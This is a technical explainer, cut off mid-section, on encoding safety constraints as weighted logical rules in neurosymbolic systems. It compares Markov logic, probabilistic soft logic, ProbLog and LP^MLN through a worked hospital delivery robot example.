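# Encoding safety constraints as weighted logical rules in neurosymbolic systems

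## Weighted rules and the systems they constrain

A weighted logical rule is a statement in formal logic, such as "if a person is near, do not move", paired with a number that sets how strongly the statement counts. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, and some use weighted rules to shape or override what a network has learned. In safety work, the rules express constraints, such as what a robot may do near people or which requests a chatbot must refuse. The network produces uncertain estimates about the situation (for example, that someone is probably in the corridor), and the rules turn those estimates into limits on what the system does.

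In the 1990s David Poole introduced probabilistic logic programs, in which logical facts carry probabilities, and Taisuke Sato supplied the first algorithm for learning those probabilities from data, as Marra, Dumančić and colleagues recount in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (2024). Other researchers attached weights to whole formulas. The wider field, statistical relational learning, produced the three rule languages most relevant here: Markov logic networks, probabilistic soft logic and ProbLog. These methods handled uncertainty well but scaled poorly, because they combined logic with probability and each is computationally hard by itself. Feldstein, Dilkas and colleagues give this as one motive for adding neural networks in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic AI Landscape by Architectures* (2024). Researchers began adding them in the late 2010s. One technique,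 semantic loss, penalises a network during training for outputs that break a formula. Another, DeepProbLog, feeds a network's outputs into a logic program as probabilistic facts. Feldstein and colleagues also observed that few machine learning practitioners had adopted any of these methods. By August 2026 Thanapalasingam, in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), described the field as "rapidly gaining attention", but that paper's definition of the field is broad enough to include Google DeepMind's Alpha systems, and weighted safety rules are a small part of what it covers.

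### Why write a rule down

The usual alternative is to have a network learn the constraint from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how this works in content moderation. People write a policy, label thousands of posts according to it, and train a classifier on the labelled posts. The classifier isn't given the policy, so it has to infer it from what those posts have in common, and changing the policy requires retraining.

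That is good enough for many tasks, but safety poses a particular difficulty. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) notes that developers often treat requirements as "implicitly encoded in the data", but accidents are rare, so the data contain little information about them. *World2Rules* (2026), a system that learns safety rules for aviation, starts from the same imbalance. Records of normal operation are abundant, while records of violations are few and noisy.

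A neural network can fail to learn a constraint even when every training example satisfies it. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 logical requirements to a set of driving videos, restricting the labels that a model may attach to an object in the scene. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Every labelled object in the videos satisfied these requirements. Yet *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) reports that when six models, all state of the art at the time, were trained on the videos, at least 89% of their predictions broke one or more requirements at every confidence threshold tested. This figure should be read with caution because 243 requirements give a model many ways to fail, the models are now old, and an impossible label does not necessarily cause a collision.

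People can also read a written rule, check it against the other rules and argue about it before anything goes wrong. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to identify. It also lists drawbacks. Rules miss situations that nobody foresaw, and they can do harm when a system follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment, and thinks rules make the most sense where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. This reasoning supports rules for a short list of serious harms more than it supports rules for behaviour in general.

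OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform its own model that reads the policy as text and reasons from it. Where labels are plentiful and the policy is stable, a rule may add little accuracy, and the reason to use one is to control particular outputs.

### A delivery robot with two rules

Hospital delivery robots are a convenient example. Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro* describes 24 robots that have carried medicines and specimens around a hospital in Toyota City since 2023. Their original software slowed and stopped the robot when anything blocked its path, then planned a new route if the stop went on too long. This worked around staff, who knew to step aside, but led to long stops and repeated replanning around patients. The engineer in charge calls the old approach "very safe", but it was a poor way to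 get deliveries through a crowd. Diligent Robotics, an American company, had the same problem. In The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), its chief executive says the first generation of its Moxi robot "often had to move conservatively".

Suppose, then, an imaginary hospital robot with two rules, where the arrow means "if the left side holds, so must the right":

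- PersonNear ⇒ not Move
- Urgent ⇒ Move

PersonNear, Urgent and Move are *predicates*, properties or relations that can be true or false of something. Written in full, the first rule would have variables that range over every person and every robot in the building. Replacing those variables with particular objects, such as this nurse and robot 7, gives a *ground instance*. With 24 robots and ten people in the building, one rule has 240 ground instances. Much of the appeal of logic is that a single rule can cover so many cases, but the number of instances also causes much of the later trouble with speed.

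For a single robot, the short form above involves three statements: someone is near, the delivery is urgent, and the robot moves. A *possible world* assigns true or false to each statement, so there are eight possible worlds. The table groups them by situation.

| Person near? | Urgent? | If the robot moves | If the robot stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | breaks neither rule | breaks neither rule |
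| Yes | No | breaks PersonNear ⇒ not Move | breaks neither rule |
| No | Yes | breaks neither rule | breaks Urgent ⇒ Move |
| Yes | Yes | breaks PersonNear ⇒ not Move | breaks Urgent ⇒ Move |

The top row often confuses newcomers to logic. When nobody is near and nothing is urgent, both rules hold whatever the robot does, because an "if" rule does not constrain worlds where its condition is false. Any behavior the designer wants in that situation needs a separate rule.

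A *hard rule* is one that no accepted output may break, given the predicate values supplied. If both rules are hard, the robot in the bottom row, with an urgent delivery and a person in front of it, has no acceptable action. Classical logic makes this worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction, including both "move" and "do not move". A *soft rule* has a finite weight, and a system can break it and incur a penalty. Marra and colleagues describe a hard rule as the limiting case, in which the weight is infinite. If both robot rules are soft, the robot waits when PersonNear ⇒ not Move has the larger weight and drives on when the other rule does. The logic does not determine which weight should be larger, so someone has to choose.

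### What the weight is for

One reason to weight rules is that they can conflict. In *Markov logic networks*, Richardson and Domingos (2006) proposed to "soften" logical constraints so that a world that breaks one is less probable rather than impossible. *Recursive Random Fields* points out that even an inconsistent set of rules can then be useful, because worlds that break fewer rules are still more probable than worlds that break more.

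Rules also have exceptions. Richardson and Domingos remark that in most domains it is very difficult to find non-trivial statements that are always true, and that such statements capture only a fraction of what people know. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), which also presents the ROAD-R data, notes that the list of driving requirements doesn't include one that pedestrians cross at crossings, since real pedestrians often don't. A soft rule with a modest weight could have kept that knowledge. In the hospital, a patient asleep in a bed against the corridor wall is near the robot but in no danger from it, and a hard PersonNear rule would hold the robot there until somebody moved the bed.

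A camera system rarely reports with certainty that a person is near. It might give a probability of 0.7, and the shape may turn out to be a coat on a stand. A rule that accepts only true or false needs a cut-off and ignores any detection below it. A probabilistic rule language can use the 0.7 in the decision. This probability is easy to confuse with the rule's weight, but it measures confidence that the condition holds, while the weight measures how much breaking the rule counts against a possible world.

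A rule's weight can mean two things. Richardson and Domingos fit weights to data, so a high weight means that the rule mostly holds in the data. A safety engineer usually wants a high weight to mean a large penalty for breaking the rule. If a fleet often squeezes past people, PersonNear ⇒ not Move would get a low learned weight, but that would not justify letting the fleet continue.

### Detectors, rule layer, action

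A working system needs *predicate detectors*, neural networks that estimate from raw input whether each predicate is true, and a *rule layer*, which holds the rules and reasons with them. The rule layer's result must be able to block or replace the system's actions. In the robot, a camera network might assign PersonNear a value of 0.9, while Urgent comes from the pharmacy's order system and needs no network. The rule layer compares moving with staying, and its result affects the robot's movement only if the motion controller has to follow it.

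Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, built the first two parts for robot arms. An object detector finds objects in a photograph, a small network estimates predicates such as whether the gripper is holding scissors, and a reasoner combines these estimates under rules that experts wrote in advance. One rule classifies holding a sharp object close to a person as unsafe. The reasoner is differentiable, so a label for the whole scene ("this breaks the rule") can train the predicate detectors without a separate label for every predicate. This saves a lot of annotation but risks a reasoning shortcut, where the network's outputs satisfy the rules even though its predicates have the wrong meanings. Ye and colleagues checked the individual predicates, but with only five test images for each.

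Across all seven tasks, the system judged 92% of scenes correctly. Two vision-language models with the rules written into their prompts judged 48% and 55% correctly, but these were small models, with four and nine billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Plain classifiers, each trained on one task without rules, scored between 79% and 98%, so on several tasks training on ordinary examples worked nearly as well. The rules add an explanation of each verdict and make it possible to extend the system by writing another rule. The system labels a still image as safe or unsafe but does not control a robot, so someone else would have to build the third part, the enforced action.

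*PL-Guard* (2026) applies the same arrangement to text. It is a guardrail, a component that checks what goes into or comes out of a language model. Neural networks estimate policy predicates from a request and its answer, and a ProbLog program works out which rules the pair breaks. On the XSTest test set, PL-Guard let through substantially fewer unsafe answers than the unprotected model or a second language model acting as judge, but it also refused more harmless requests.

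All of these systems depend on their detectors. Toyota's robots at first could not tell people from objects, so a rule about people would have had nothing to apply to. The company had to build a person detector from a laser scanner and a fisheye camera, and trials on the wards showed that the robot still could not smoothly avoid people beside or behind it. Ye and colleagues likewise report that their reasoner has no information about objects the detector misses, and that the system may miss a violation if the experts omit the relevant rule.

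### Accuracy, compliance and safety

Papers on neurosymbolic systems tend to mix three achievements: *accuracy*, where the rules help the network make better predictions; *compliance*, where the outputs obey the rules; and *safety*, where the whole system does less harm. Giunchiglia and colleagues list better performance and guaranteed compliance as separate results. The distinction is necessary because an output can obey the rules and still be wrong. If a model labels a red traffic light both red and green, deleting either label restores compliance, but deleting the red one makes the car treat the light as green.

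The delivery robot shows just as clearly that complying with a rule does not guarantee safety. If a faulty detector always reports an empty corridor, the rule layer will register no violations of PersonNear ⇒ not Move, even when the robot runs into people. A robot that never moves also satisfies the rule perfectly, but it delivers no medicine. The AMLAS guidance therefore asks developers to tie the requirements they class as safety requirements to actual safety outcomes. *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, an April 2026 conference tutorial by Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, says that methods are hard to compare because some improve accuracy and others mainly improve constraint satisfaction.

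Even a simple rule can be hard to turn into safe behaviour. In the US, a car must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had already recalled its software in 2025, and the new query concerns whether that recall worked, as Chen reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). An open query does not establish a cause, but in any system of this kind the fault could lie in perception, in a competing objective, or in turning the decision to stop into braking.

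The value of a weighted rule layer therefore depends on four things. The first is whether people can write the rules. Oneto and colleagues call this work labour-intensive and warn that rules learned automatically can be brittle. The second is whether the output actually changes when the layer detects a violation. The third is whether the system resolves conflicts between rules as its designers intended, including in combinations they never tried. The fourth is whether the reasoning is fast enough. Feldstein and colleagues note that the computation required for logical inference generally grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary and the length of the formulas. Toyota's improved robot starts to change course about six metres before it passes someone coming the other way, and a rule layer on the robot would have to finish reasoning by then.

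## Choosing a rule language

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot give PersonNear ⇒ not Move a weight of 2 and Urgent ⇒ Move a weight of 1. What the robot does also depends on the rule language, because each language interprets weights differently. In Markov logic, a weight of 2 changes the odds of a possible world. In probabilistic soft logic (PSL), it sets the penalty for each unit of violation. In ProbLog, a weight of 2 is invalid because only probabilities are allowed.

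Marra and colleagues divide rule languages by how they use a rule. Markov logic and PSL use it as a constraint that relates several statements without a direction between them. ProbLog uses it as a step in a proof, from conditions to a conclusion. This difference determines whether a rule about moving can change the system's estimate that a person is there.

### Markov logic

A Markov logic network (MLN) pairs each first-order formula with a real number. Given a list of objects, it assigns every possible world x the probability

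P(x) = exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x)) / Z

Here wᵢ is the weight of formula i, and nᵢ(x) is the number of its ground instances that are true in x. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With one robot and one person, each rule has a single ground instance. Take the hard case, where somebody is near and the delivery is urgent. If the robot moves, only Urgent ⇒ Move holds, and the world scores e¹. If it stays, only PersonNear ⇒ not Move holds, and the world scores e². The other six worlds contradict what the robot has observed, so they drop out:

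P(Move) = e / (e + e²) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27

The robot stays still if the rule layer picks the most probable world, but would drive at the person about one time in four if the layer sampled from the distribution instead.

Richardson and Domingos interpret a weight as the log odds between a world where the formula is true and one where it is false, other things being equal. If PersonNear ⇒ not Move is the only rule and has weight 2, staying is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as moving when someone is near, so the robot stays with probability 0.88. But other things are seldom equal when rules share a predicate. If a second rule with weight 1 favors moving when a delivery is urgent, an urgent delivery lowers the odds of staying to e²⁻¹ ≈ 2.7 and the probability to 0.73, even though the safety rule's weight is still 2. A designer therefore can't tell from that weight alone how reliably the robot will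 stop. Weights also add up over ground instances, so several urgent deliveries can outweigh the presence of one person.

Rules about movement can also change the network's estimate of whether a person is present. Suppose the camera puts the chance of a person at 0.8. A designer can enter this figure as a separate formula, PersonNear, with weight ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Richardson and Domingos found it useful to add such single-predicate formulas, which roughly capture how often a predicate is true. With an urgent delivery waiting, the network then gives PersonNear a probability of only 0.60, and Move 0.46. Every world that contains a person breaks one of the two rules, while a world without one can satisfy both, so the rules shift probability towards an empty corridor. Keeping the camera's 0.8 fixed and averaging over the cases with and without a person gives a lower probability for Move, 0.8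 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73 ≈ 0.36. A designer who does not want rules about movement to alter the camera's estimate has to do this averaging outside the network.

Basic Markov logic assumes that the model has a name for every object in the world. If a hospital visitor has no name in the model, the rule PersonNear ⇒ not Move has no ground instance for that visitor and cannot protect them. Richardson and Domingos relax the assumption by adding spare names for unknown objects and, if the number of unknown objects isn't known, a probability distribution over that number.

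### Probabilistic soft logic

PSL lets a statement take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). It combines values with the Łukasiewicz operators, which agree with ordinary logic at the two ends:

- not A = 1 − A
- A and B = max(0, A + B − 1)
- A or B = min(1, A + B)

A rule A ⇒ B holds fully when B is at least as true as A. When it isn't, the shortfall A − B is the rule's *distance to satisfaction*. As a function of the truth values, this distance is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line, a shape known as a hinge. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, define the probability density of a full set of truth values y as

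P(y) = exp(−Σ wⱼ dⱼ(y)^pⱼ) / Z

where dⱼ is the distance to satisfaction of ground instance j, wⱼ is its weight and pⱼ is 1 or 2. Inference usually looks for the most probable y, which is the one with the smallest total penalty. This is a convex optimization problem, so it scales much better than its true-or-false counterpart.

Let PersonNear be 0.8 and Urgent 1, and write m for the value of Move. The conclusion "not Move" has the value 1 − m, so PersonNear ⇒ not Move has distance max(0, m − 0.2). Urgent ⇒ Move has distance 1 − m. With linear hinges (p = 1), PSL minimises

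2 × max(0, m − 0.2) + (1 − m)

Raising m from 0 to 0.2 adds no penalty under the safety rule and brings the urgency rule closer to satisfaction. Beyond 0.2, each increase adds twice as much penalty under the safety rule as it removes under the urgency rule, so the minimum is at Move = 0.2. Squaring both distances (p = 2) moves the minimum to m = 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47.

Bach and colleagues call the linear version "winner take all". Raising the safety weight from 2 to 200 leaves Move at 0.2, but lowering it to 0.9 makes Move jump to 1. With squared hinges, the answer changes gradually as the weight changes. Squared hinges also handle competing evidence better. Suppose one detector scores a shape at 0.9 for a person, another scores it at 0.6 for a coat stand, and a hard constraint limits the sum of the two values to at most 1. With linear hinges, person = 0.4 and coat stand = 0.6 is one of many equally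 good answers, although the evidence for a person is stronger. Squared hinges give 0.65 for person and 0.35 for coat stand.

The motor controller needs a command to go or wait, but a Move value of 0.47 is only the point where two penalties balance. If the robot moved with probability 0.47, it would drive at the person almost half the time. A cut-off of 0.5 stops the robot and a cut-off of 0.4 sends it forward, and the rules give no reason to choose one cut-off over the other. Treating 0.47 as a share of top speed makes more sense, but then the designers should have defined the predicate as a speed, and PersonNear should measure closeness instead of the camera's confidence. Bach and colleagues leave this interpretation to the application, so the values can be degrees of belief, rankings, or quantities that really are continuous, such as sensor readings.

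The linear version is also connected to an approximation method for true-or-false rules. The method makes a statement with value y true with probability ½y + ¼, which guarantees, on average, at least three quarters of the best achievable total weight. If the person and the urgency are both certain, linear hinges give Move = 0, but this rounding would still send the robot forward one time in four. A further step that fixes the variables one by one would keep the robot still. The guarantee covers only total weight, so any particular rule may still be broken.

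Hard rules also need care. *Rule Specification*, the PSL manual from the language's developers at LINQS, defines a rule without a weight as a strict constraint. But when PersonNear is 0.8, a strict PersonNear ⇒ not Move only requires Move to be at most 0.2. Long conditions can leave a rule with no effect. If a rule has five conditions joined by "and", each with the value 0.8, the Łukasiewicz operator gives the whole condition a value of 0, even though five independent events with probability 0.8 would all occur about a third of the time.

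### ProbLog

A ProbLog program consists of facts with probabilities and ordinary logical clauses. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) explains what such a program means. Each probabilistic fact is included or left out independently of the others. A *total choice* consists of one such decision for every fact, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those decisions. The clauses then determine everything else, so each total choice produces exactly one possible world. The probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true.

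The robot's safety question takes four lines:

```
0.8::person_near.
0.9::contact.
harm :- move, person_near, contact.
safe :- \+ harm.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and `\+` means "not". The fact `contact` is true when moving would hurt a person who is near. To model the robot driving on, the designers add `move` as a fact. Harm then follows only when both probabilistic facts are true, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so P(safe given Move) = 0.28. If the robot stays, P(safe) = 1.

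This program doesn't represent urgency. Adding the clause `move :- urgent` would state that urgent deliveries make the robot move, which predicts its behaviour but doesn't justify it. Designers have to represent the value of a fast delivery elsewhere, for example in the rewards they assign to outcomes. If harm subtracts 100 points and an urgent delivery adds 10, moving is worth 10 − 0.72 × 100 = −62 and staying is worth 0. With these rewards, moving is better than staying only when the probability that a person is present is below about 0.11. People can debate each of these figures separately, which is harder with a weight of 2 against a weight of 1.

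The clauses do not change the camera's probability of 0.8, because ProbLog revises a fact's probability only in response to evidence. In an example from Fierens and colleagues, the probability of a burglary rises from a prior of 0.1 to 0.36 when the program receives evidence that a neighbour has called about the alarm.

ProbLog's riskiest assumption for safety work is that its probabilistic facts are independent. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 10% of people. A program that lists the two failures as separate facts computes a 1% chance that both miss the same person. If both sensors tend to miss people in the same cluttered areas, the true figure could be close to 10%. Designers can add clutter as a fact that affects both sensors, but only if they anticipate the problem.

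ProbLog also makes the *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything no clause can derive as false. Given only the rule "a if b", classical logic allows three possible worlds, including one where a is true and b is false, while a logic program allows only the world where both are false. The assumption is a sensible default for actions, since a robot stays put when no clause derives a movement. It is dangerous for `safe`, which means only that none of the listed harms occurs. If the robot drags a cable across the corridor and no clause mentions cables, the program still assigns `safe` a probability of 1.

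The same assumption lets ProbLog define relations step by step. Suppose the robot must not enter any room that it can reach from an isolation ward without passing a disinfection point. Two clauses can define a room as reachable if a door leads to it directly or to another room from which it is reachable. Markov logic can require reachability to carry over from room to room, but Fierens and colleagues point out that it cannot in general state that nothing else is reachable, so worlds where a sealed storeroom counts as reachable would also satisfy its rules. This limit applies to general rules with variables, since any ProbLog program without variables has an equivalent MLN.

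### Rules with exceptions

The earlier example of a patient asleep in a bed against the corridor wall needs a rule with an exception. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming, handles exceptions well. Its solutions, called *stable models*, are possible worlds in which every true statement has support from some rule. In *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics*, Lee and Wang (2016) add Markov-logic weights to such rules and call the language LP^MLN. If a possible world is a stable model of the rules that hold in it, its score is exp(sum of those rules' weights). Otherwise, its score is 0. A world's probability is its score divided by the total score of all worlds.

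For the robot, the weight-1 rule becomes "move if urgent", the weight-2 rule becomes "never move with a person near", and the observations are hard facts. The table compares the results when both conditions are known for certain. The ProbLog column differs from the others because that program estimates the consequence of moving.

| Person near? | Urgent? | Markov logic: P(Move) | LP^MLN: P(Move) | PSL, squared hinges: value of Move | ProbLog: P(safe given Move) |
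|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.50 | 0 | any value | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| No | Yes | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

LP^MLN and Markov logic agree whenever the delivery is urgent. When it is not, no rule supports moving, so LP^MLN excludes it, while Markov logic makes moving and staying equally likely in an empty corridor. A designer can get a similar default in Markov logic or PSL by putting a small weight on "not Move", which LINQS calls a negative prior.

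The difference matters more once exceptions appear. Suppose the safety rule becomes "never move with a person near, unless that person is exempt", and nobody has recorded whether the person is exempt. In Markov logic, the probability of moving in the urgent case rises from 0.27 to 0.61, because a world in which the person is exempt satisfies both rules. In LP^MLN it stays at 0.27, because no rule supports the exemption. The designers can later add "a patient is exempt if asleep in a bed against the wall" without editing the safety rule, and the exception will apply to such patients. This reasoning is *non-monotonic*, meaning that conclusions can be withdrawn when new information arrives, which never happens in classical logic. Designers using Markov logic can get the same result by marking everyone without a record as not exempt, but they have to do so for every exception.

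ProbLog's "not" works similarly, but ProbLog excludes some programs that LP^MLN allows. For example, a program with two rules might make each of two robots at a narrow door wait unless the other does. This program has two stable models, one for each robot waiting. If both rules are hard, LP^MLN gives each model a probability of one half. ProbLog excludes the program because it requires every total choice to lead to a single world.

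Both languages treat missing information as false, so it matters whether a rule checks for danger or for safety. A robot whose camera has come unplugged may drive under the rule "move if no person is near", but under "move only if the path is clear" it waits until a sensor reports a clear path.

LP^MLN allows hard rules to be violated. If they conflict, the original definition favours the worlds that satisfy the most of them. If both robot rules are hard and the two observations remain hard facts, four outcomes are equally probable: the robot breaks the safety rule, the robot breaks the urgency rule, the model discards the observation of urgency, or the model discards the observation of a person. The robot moves in two of the four. *Weight Learning in a Probabilistic Extension of Answer Set Programs* (2018) considers only programs whose stable models satisfy every hard rule. A safety system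 should make the same restriction and treat it as an error if no such model exists.

Lee and Wang show that every MLN and every well-defined ProbLog program has an LP^MLN version with the same probabilities. A ProbLog fact with probability p, for instance, becomes a fact with weight ln p together with a rule against it with weight ln(1 − p). LP^MLN can therefore express anything that Markov logic or ProbLog can, though exact inference in it is at least as hard as in Markov logic. Its statements are either true or false, so it cannot represent PSL's truth values between 0 and 1.

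### Fuzzy frameworks

Logic tensor networks (LTNs) also use truth values between 0 and 1, but they define no probability distribution over possible worlds. Neural networks supply the truth values of predicates, and fuzzy operators combine them into a score for each rule. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), training penalises the network when its predictions violate the rules. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) makes explicit that the score depends on which operators the developer picks. Suppose PersonNear has a truth value of 0.8 and "not Move" has a truth value of 0.5. Using the operators that Marra and colleagues list, the rule PersonNear ⇒ not Move is 0.7 true under the Łukasiewicz version, about 0.63 under the product version and 0.5 under the Gödel version.

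"For all" is a kind of average. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives a common formula for the truth of a rule whose n ground instances have truth values u₁ to uₙ:

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

If the robot keeps clear of nine people and hits one, the rule "never move near a person" scores 0.9 with p = 1, 0.68 with p = 2 and 0.21 with p = 10. If it hits one person out of 100, the rule scores 0.9 even with p = 2. These averages give a network a smooth signal to learn from, but they are a poor test of whether a system has met a safety requirement, because enough good cases can hide a serious failure.

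### Time and obligation

None of these languages has a built-in way to express time. The basic robot rules describe one moment, but "wait two seconds after the person has left" and "every urgent delivery eventually arrives" describe sequences of events. Designers can add a time step to each predicate, so that Move(robot 7, step 12) becomes a separate statement. This works for short periods but multiplies the ground instances. At ten steps per second, the 240 instances of one rule in the hospital become 144,000 over a minute. Time steps also cannot express "eventually" without a deadline, because the model would have to stop at some last step. Temporal logics have operators for this purpose, such as "always" and "until". Marra and colleagues mention neurosymbolic work on these logics but leave it out of their comparison.

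Obligations are even harder to express. "The robot must not move" can be true while the robot is moving, but PersonNear ⇒ not Move describes what happens, so it is false whenever the robot moves with a person near. Adding a weight makes violations improbable but doesn't mark them as wrong. In Markov logic with the weights 2 and 1 and no camera, learning that the robot is moving lowers the probability that a person is near to 0.12. This would be a fair inference about a careful robot, but a safety monitor that relied on it would miss the violations it is meant to detect.

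Rules about what to do after a violation raise a related problem. A designer may want both "do not move near people" and "if you do move near people, go slowly". If the first rule is hard, every world where the robot moves near a person has probability zero, so the model can't determine how fast the robot should go in such a world. A common workaround is to give the obligation its own predicate. With a ProbLog clause such as `forbidden(move) :- person_near`, a query for `forbidden(move)` might return 0.8, which another component compares with the action the robot proposes. The language doesn't define how "forbidden" relates to "permitted" or "required", so the designers have to write those connections themselves.

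### Matching constraints to languages

For the delivery robot, ProbLog fits the central question best. It keeps the camera's estimate separate from the rules and returns a probability of harm, although someone must supply the chance of contact and the value of a delivery. Markov logic is better for inferring what is in the corridor from many clues that may conflict. PSL best suits quantities that are naturally continuous, such as speeds or the load on a shared lift, and LP^MLN best suits policies with many exceptions.

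Designers may not need to write a separate program for each language. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) presents software that translates many neurosymbolic languages into a common form, and *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes how a developer can switch between Boolean, fuzzy and probabilistic logic. Running the same rules under two of these logics would expose cases where the choice changes the robot's behaviour. Designers would still need to justify the rules' weights separately for each logic.

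| Language | What a number means | Cyclic rules | Exceptions | What inference returns | Constraints it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov logic | Change in log odds when a rule holds, other things being equal | Yes, but no general definitions of relations such as "reachable" | Only if the designer also fixes when each exception is false | Probability of any formula, or the most probable world | Many soft, possibly contradictory rules about uncertain facts |
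| PSL | Penalty per unit of distance to satisfaction, or of its square | Yes, as mutual constraints | As in Markov logic | Usually the most probable set of truth values between 0 and 1 | Limits and trade-offs between continuous quantities |
| ProbLog | Probability that a fact is true, independently of other facts | Yes, including definitions such as "reachable" | Yes, if each total choice gives a single world | Probability of a query given evidence, or the most probable world | Estimates of risk, and hard definitions over uncertain facts |
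| LP^MLN | As in Markov logic, but only for worlds whose true statements have support | Yes, including definitions such as "reachable" | Yes, even with several stable models | Probability of a query, or the most probable stable model | Policies with defaults, exceptions and some soft rules |

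## Writing the rules and setting their weights

Whichever language the delivery robot's designers choose, experts usually supply the rules, as they did for Ye and colleagues' robot arms. Experts can write rules about accidents that have not happened yet and so cannot appear in a log of past deliveries. They are less reliable at anticipating exceptions. A ward nurse will think of people stepping out of doorways, but perhaps not of a patient asleep against the wall.

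Hospitals also have written policies, and a language model can draft formal rules from them. However, a formula has to specify details that an ordinary sentence leaves open. For example, the policy "robots give way to people except in emergencies" doesn't say whether a robot must stop or can just slow down, or whether a late blood sample counts as an emergency. The language model will choose an answer to each question, and the resulting rule can be valid logic and still differ from what the hospital meant. Reading the formula often won't reveal the difference, so it is easier to ask staff whether the rule gives the right answer in concrete cases, such as a robot carrying blood towards a patient on crutches.

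### Learning rules from accidents

*World2Rules* learns rules about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Experts supply a vocabulary of 13 predicates, such as one for an aircraft landing on a particular runway. A language model extracts facts in this vocabulary from US crash and incident reports, which provide the dangerous examples. The safe examples come from routine airport traffic. A vision-language model extracts the same kinds of facts from airport images with aircraft tracks drawn on them. Popper, an inductive logic programming system, then searches for rules that cover the dangerous examples and none of the safe ones.

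Both extractors make mistakes, and a few false facts can prevent Popper from finding a consistent set of rules. The system therefore pairs each report with one routine scene and runs Popper on that pair alone. If no rule separates the two, it discards the pair. It then adds the remaining pairs one at a time, checking that some set of rules still fits every example accepted so far. If none does, the system removes examples from the new pair until one does. Finally, it deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many dangerous examples as the best-supported rule.

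The system learned 15 rules from 300 reports, including one that flags a collision when an aircraft crosses a runway on which another is landing. The developers tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 of them real, with 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples. The rules caught 39 of the dangerous examples and raised no false alarms, for an F1 score of 94.0% (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangers caught). Popper scored 50.8% when run once on all the extracted facts without the filtering. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 70.4% when it wrote rules directly from the reports. That score is a rough guide to how far an unchecked draft from a language model can be trusted, though newer models would probably do better.

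With only 10 accident reports, the learned rules caught 36% of the dangerous examples instead of 89%. The developers also wrote rules by hand in the same vocabulary, to confirm that it could express every test scenario, and those rules got everything right. The comparison is not fair, because they wrote the rules for those very scenarios. Still, for well-known kinds of incursion, rules written by experts might do as well as learned ones with a much simpler system.

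Two of the design choices create safety risks. The final deletion step can remove a rule about a rare kind of accident because it covers few examples, as rules that are just noise often do. The system also treats routine traffic as safe, so if pilots at some airport have a risky habit that has never led to a report, it counts their flights as evidence that the habit is harmless. The learned rules describe a single moment and have no weights, so anyone who wanted soft rules would have to set the weights separately.

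### Setting weights by hand

The weight is easy to set when there is only one rule. If the robot's only rule is PersonNear ⇒ not Move, and the designers want it to stay put in 99% of encounters, the weight is the log odds ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. *CLARK* (Khan, Gherardini and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion to get starting weights for LP^MLN rules about medical data, and then relearns them.

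The conversion fails when rules share a predicate, because each rule shifts the odds that the other was meant to set, as happened with the weights of 2 and 1. Suppose the experts also want the robot to move 95% of the time when a delivery is urgent and the corridor is empty. That gives Urgent ⇒ Move a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. When a person is near and a delivery is urgent, the log odds of staying are 4.6 − 2.9 = 1.7, so the robot stays only 84% of the time, a probability the experts did not choose.

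Designers can avoid this by asking experts about situations instead of rules, and then solving for all the weights together. If the experts want the robot to stay 99% of the time when a person is near and a delivery is urgent, the safety weight has to be 4.6 + 2.9 = 7.5. But two weights can match only two answers, and these weights also imply that the robot stays 99.95% of the time when a person is near and nothing is urgent. If the experts want a different figure there, the designers need a third rule. With dozens of rules, experts can't answer for every combination, so the designers have to ask about a sample of situations and fit the weights to the answers, as they would to data.

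### Learning weights from data

Other systems, including the language-model guardrail R2-Guard, learn their weights. The standard method looks for the weights that make the data most probable. In a Markov logic network, the slope of the data's log-probability with respect to the weight wᵢ is

∂ log P(x) / ∂wᵢ = nᵢ(x) − E[nᵢ]

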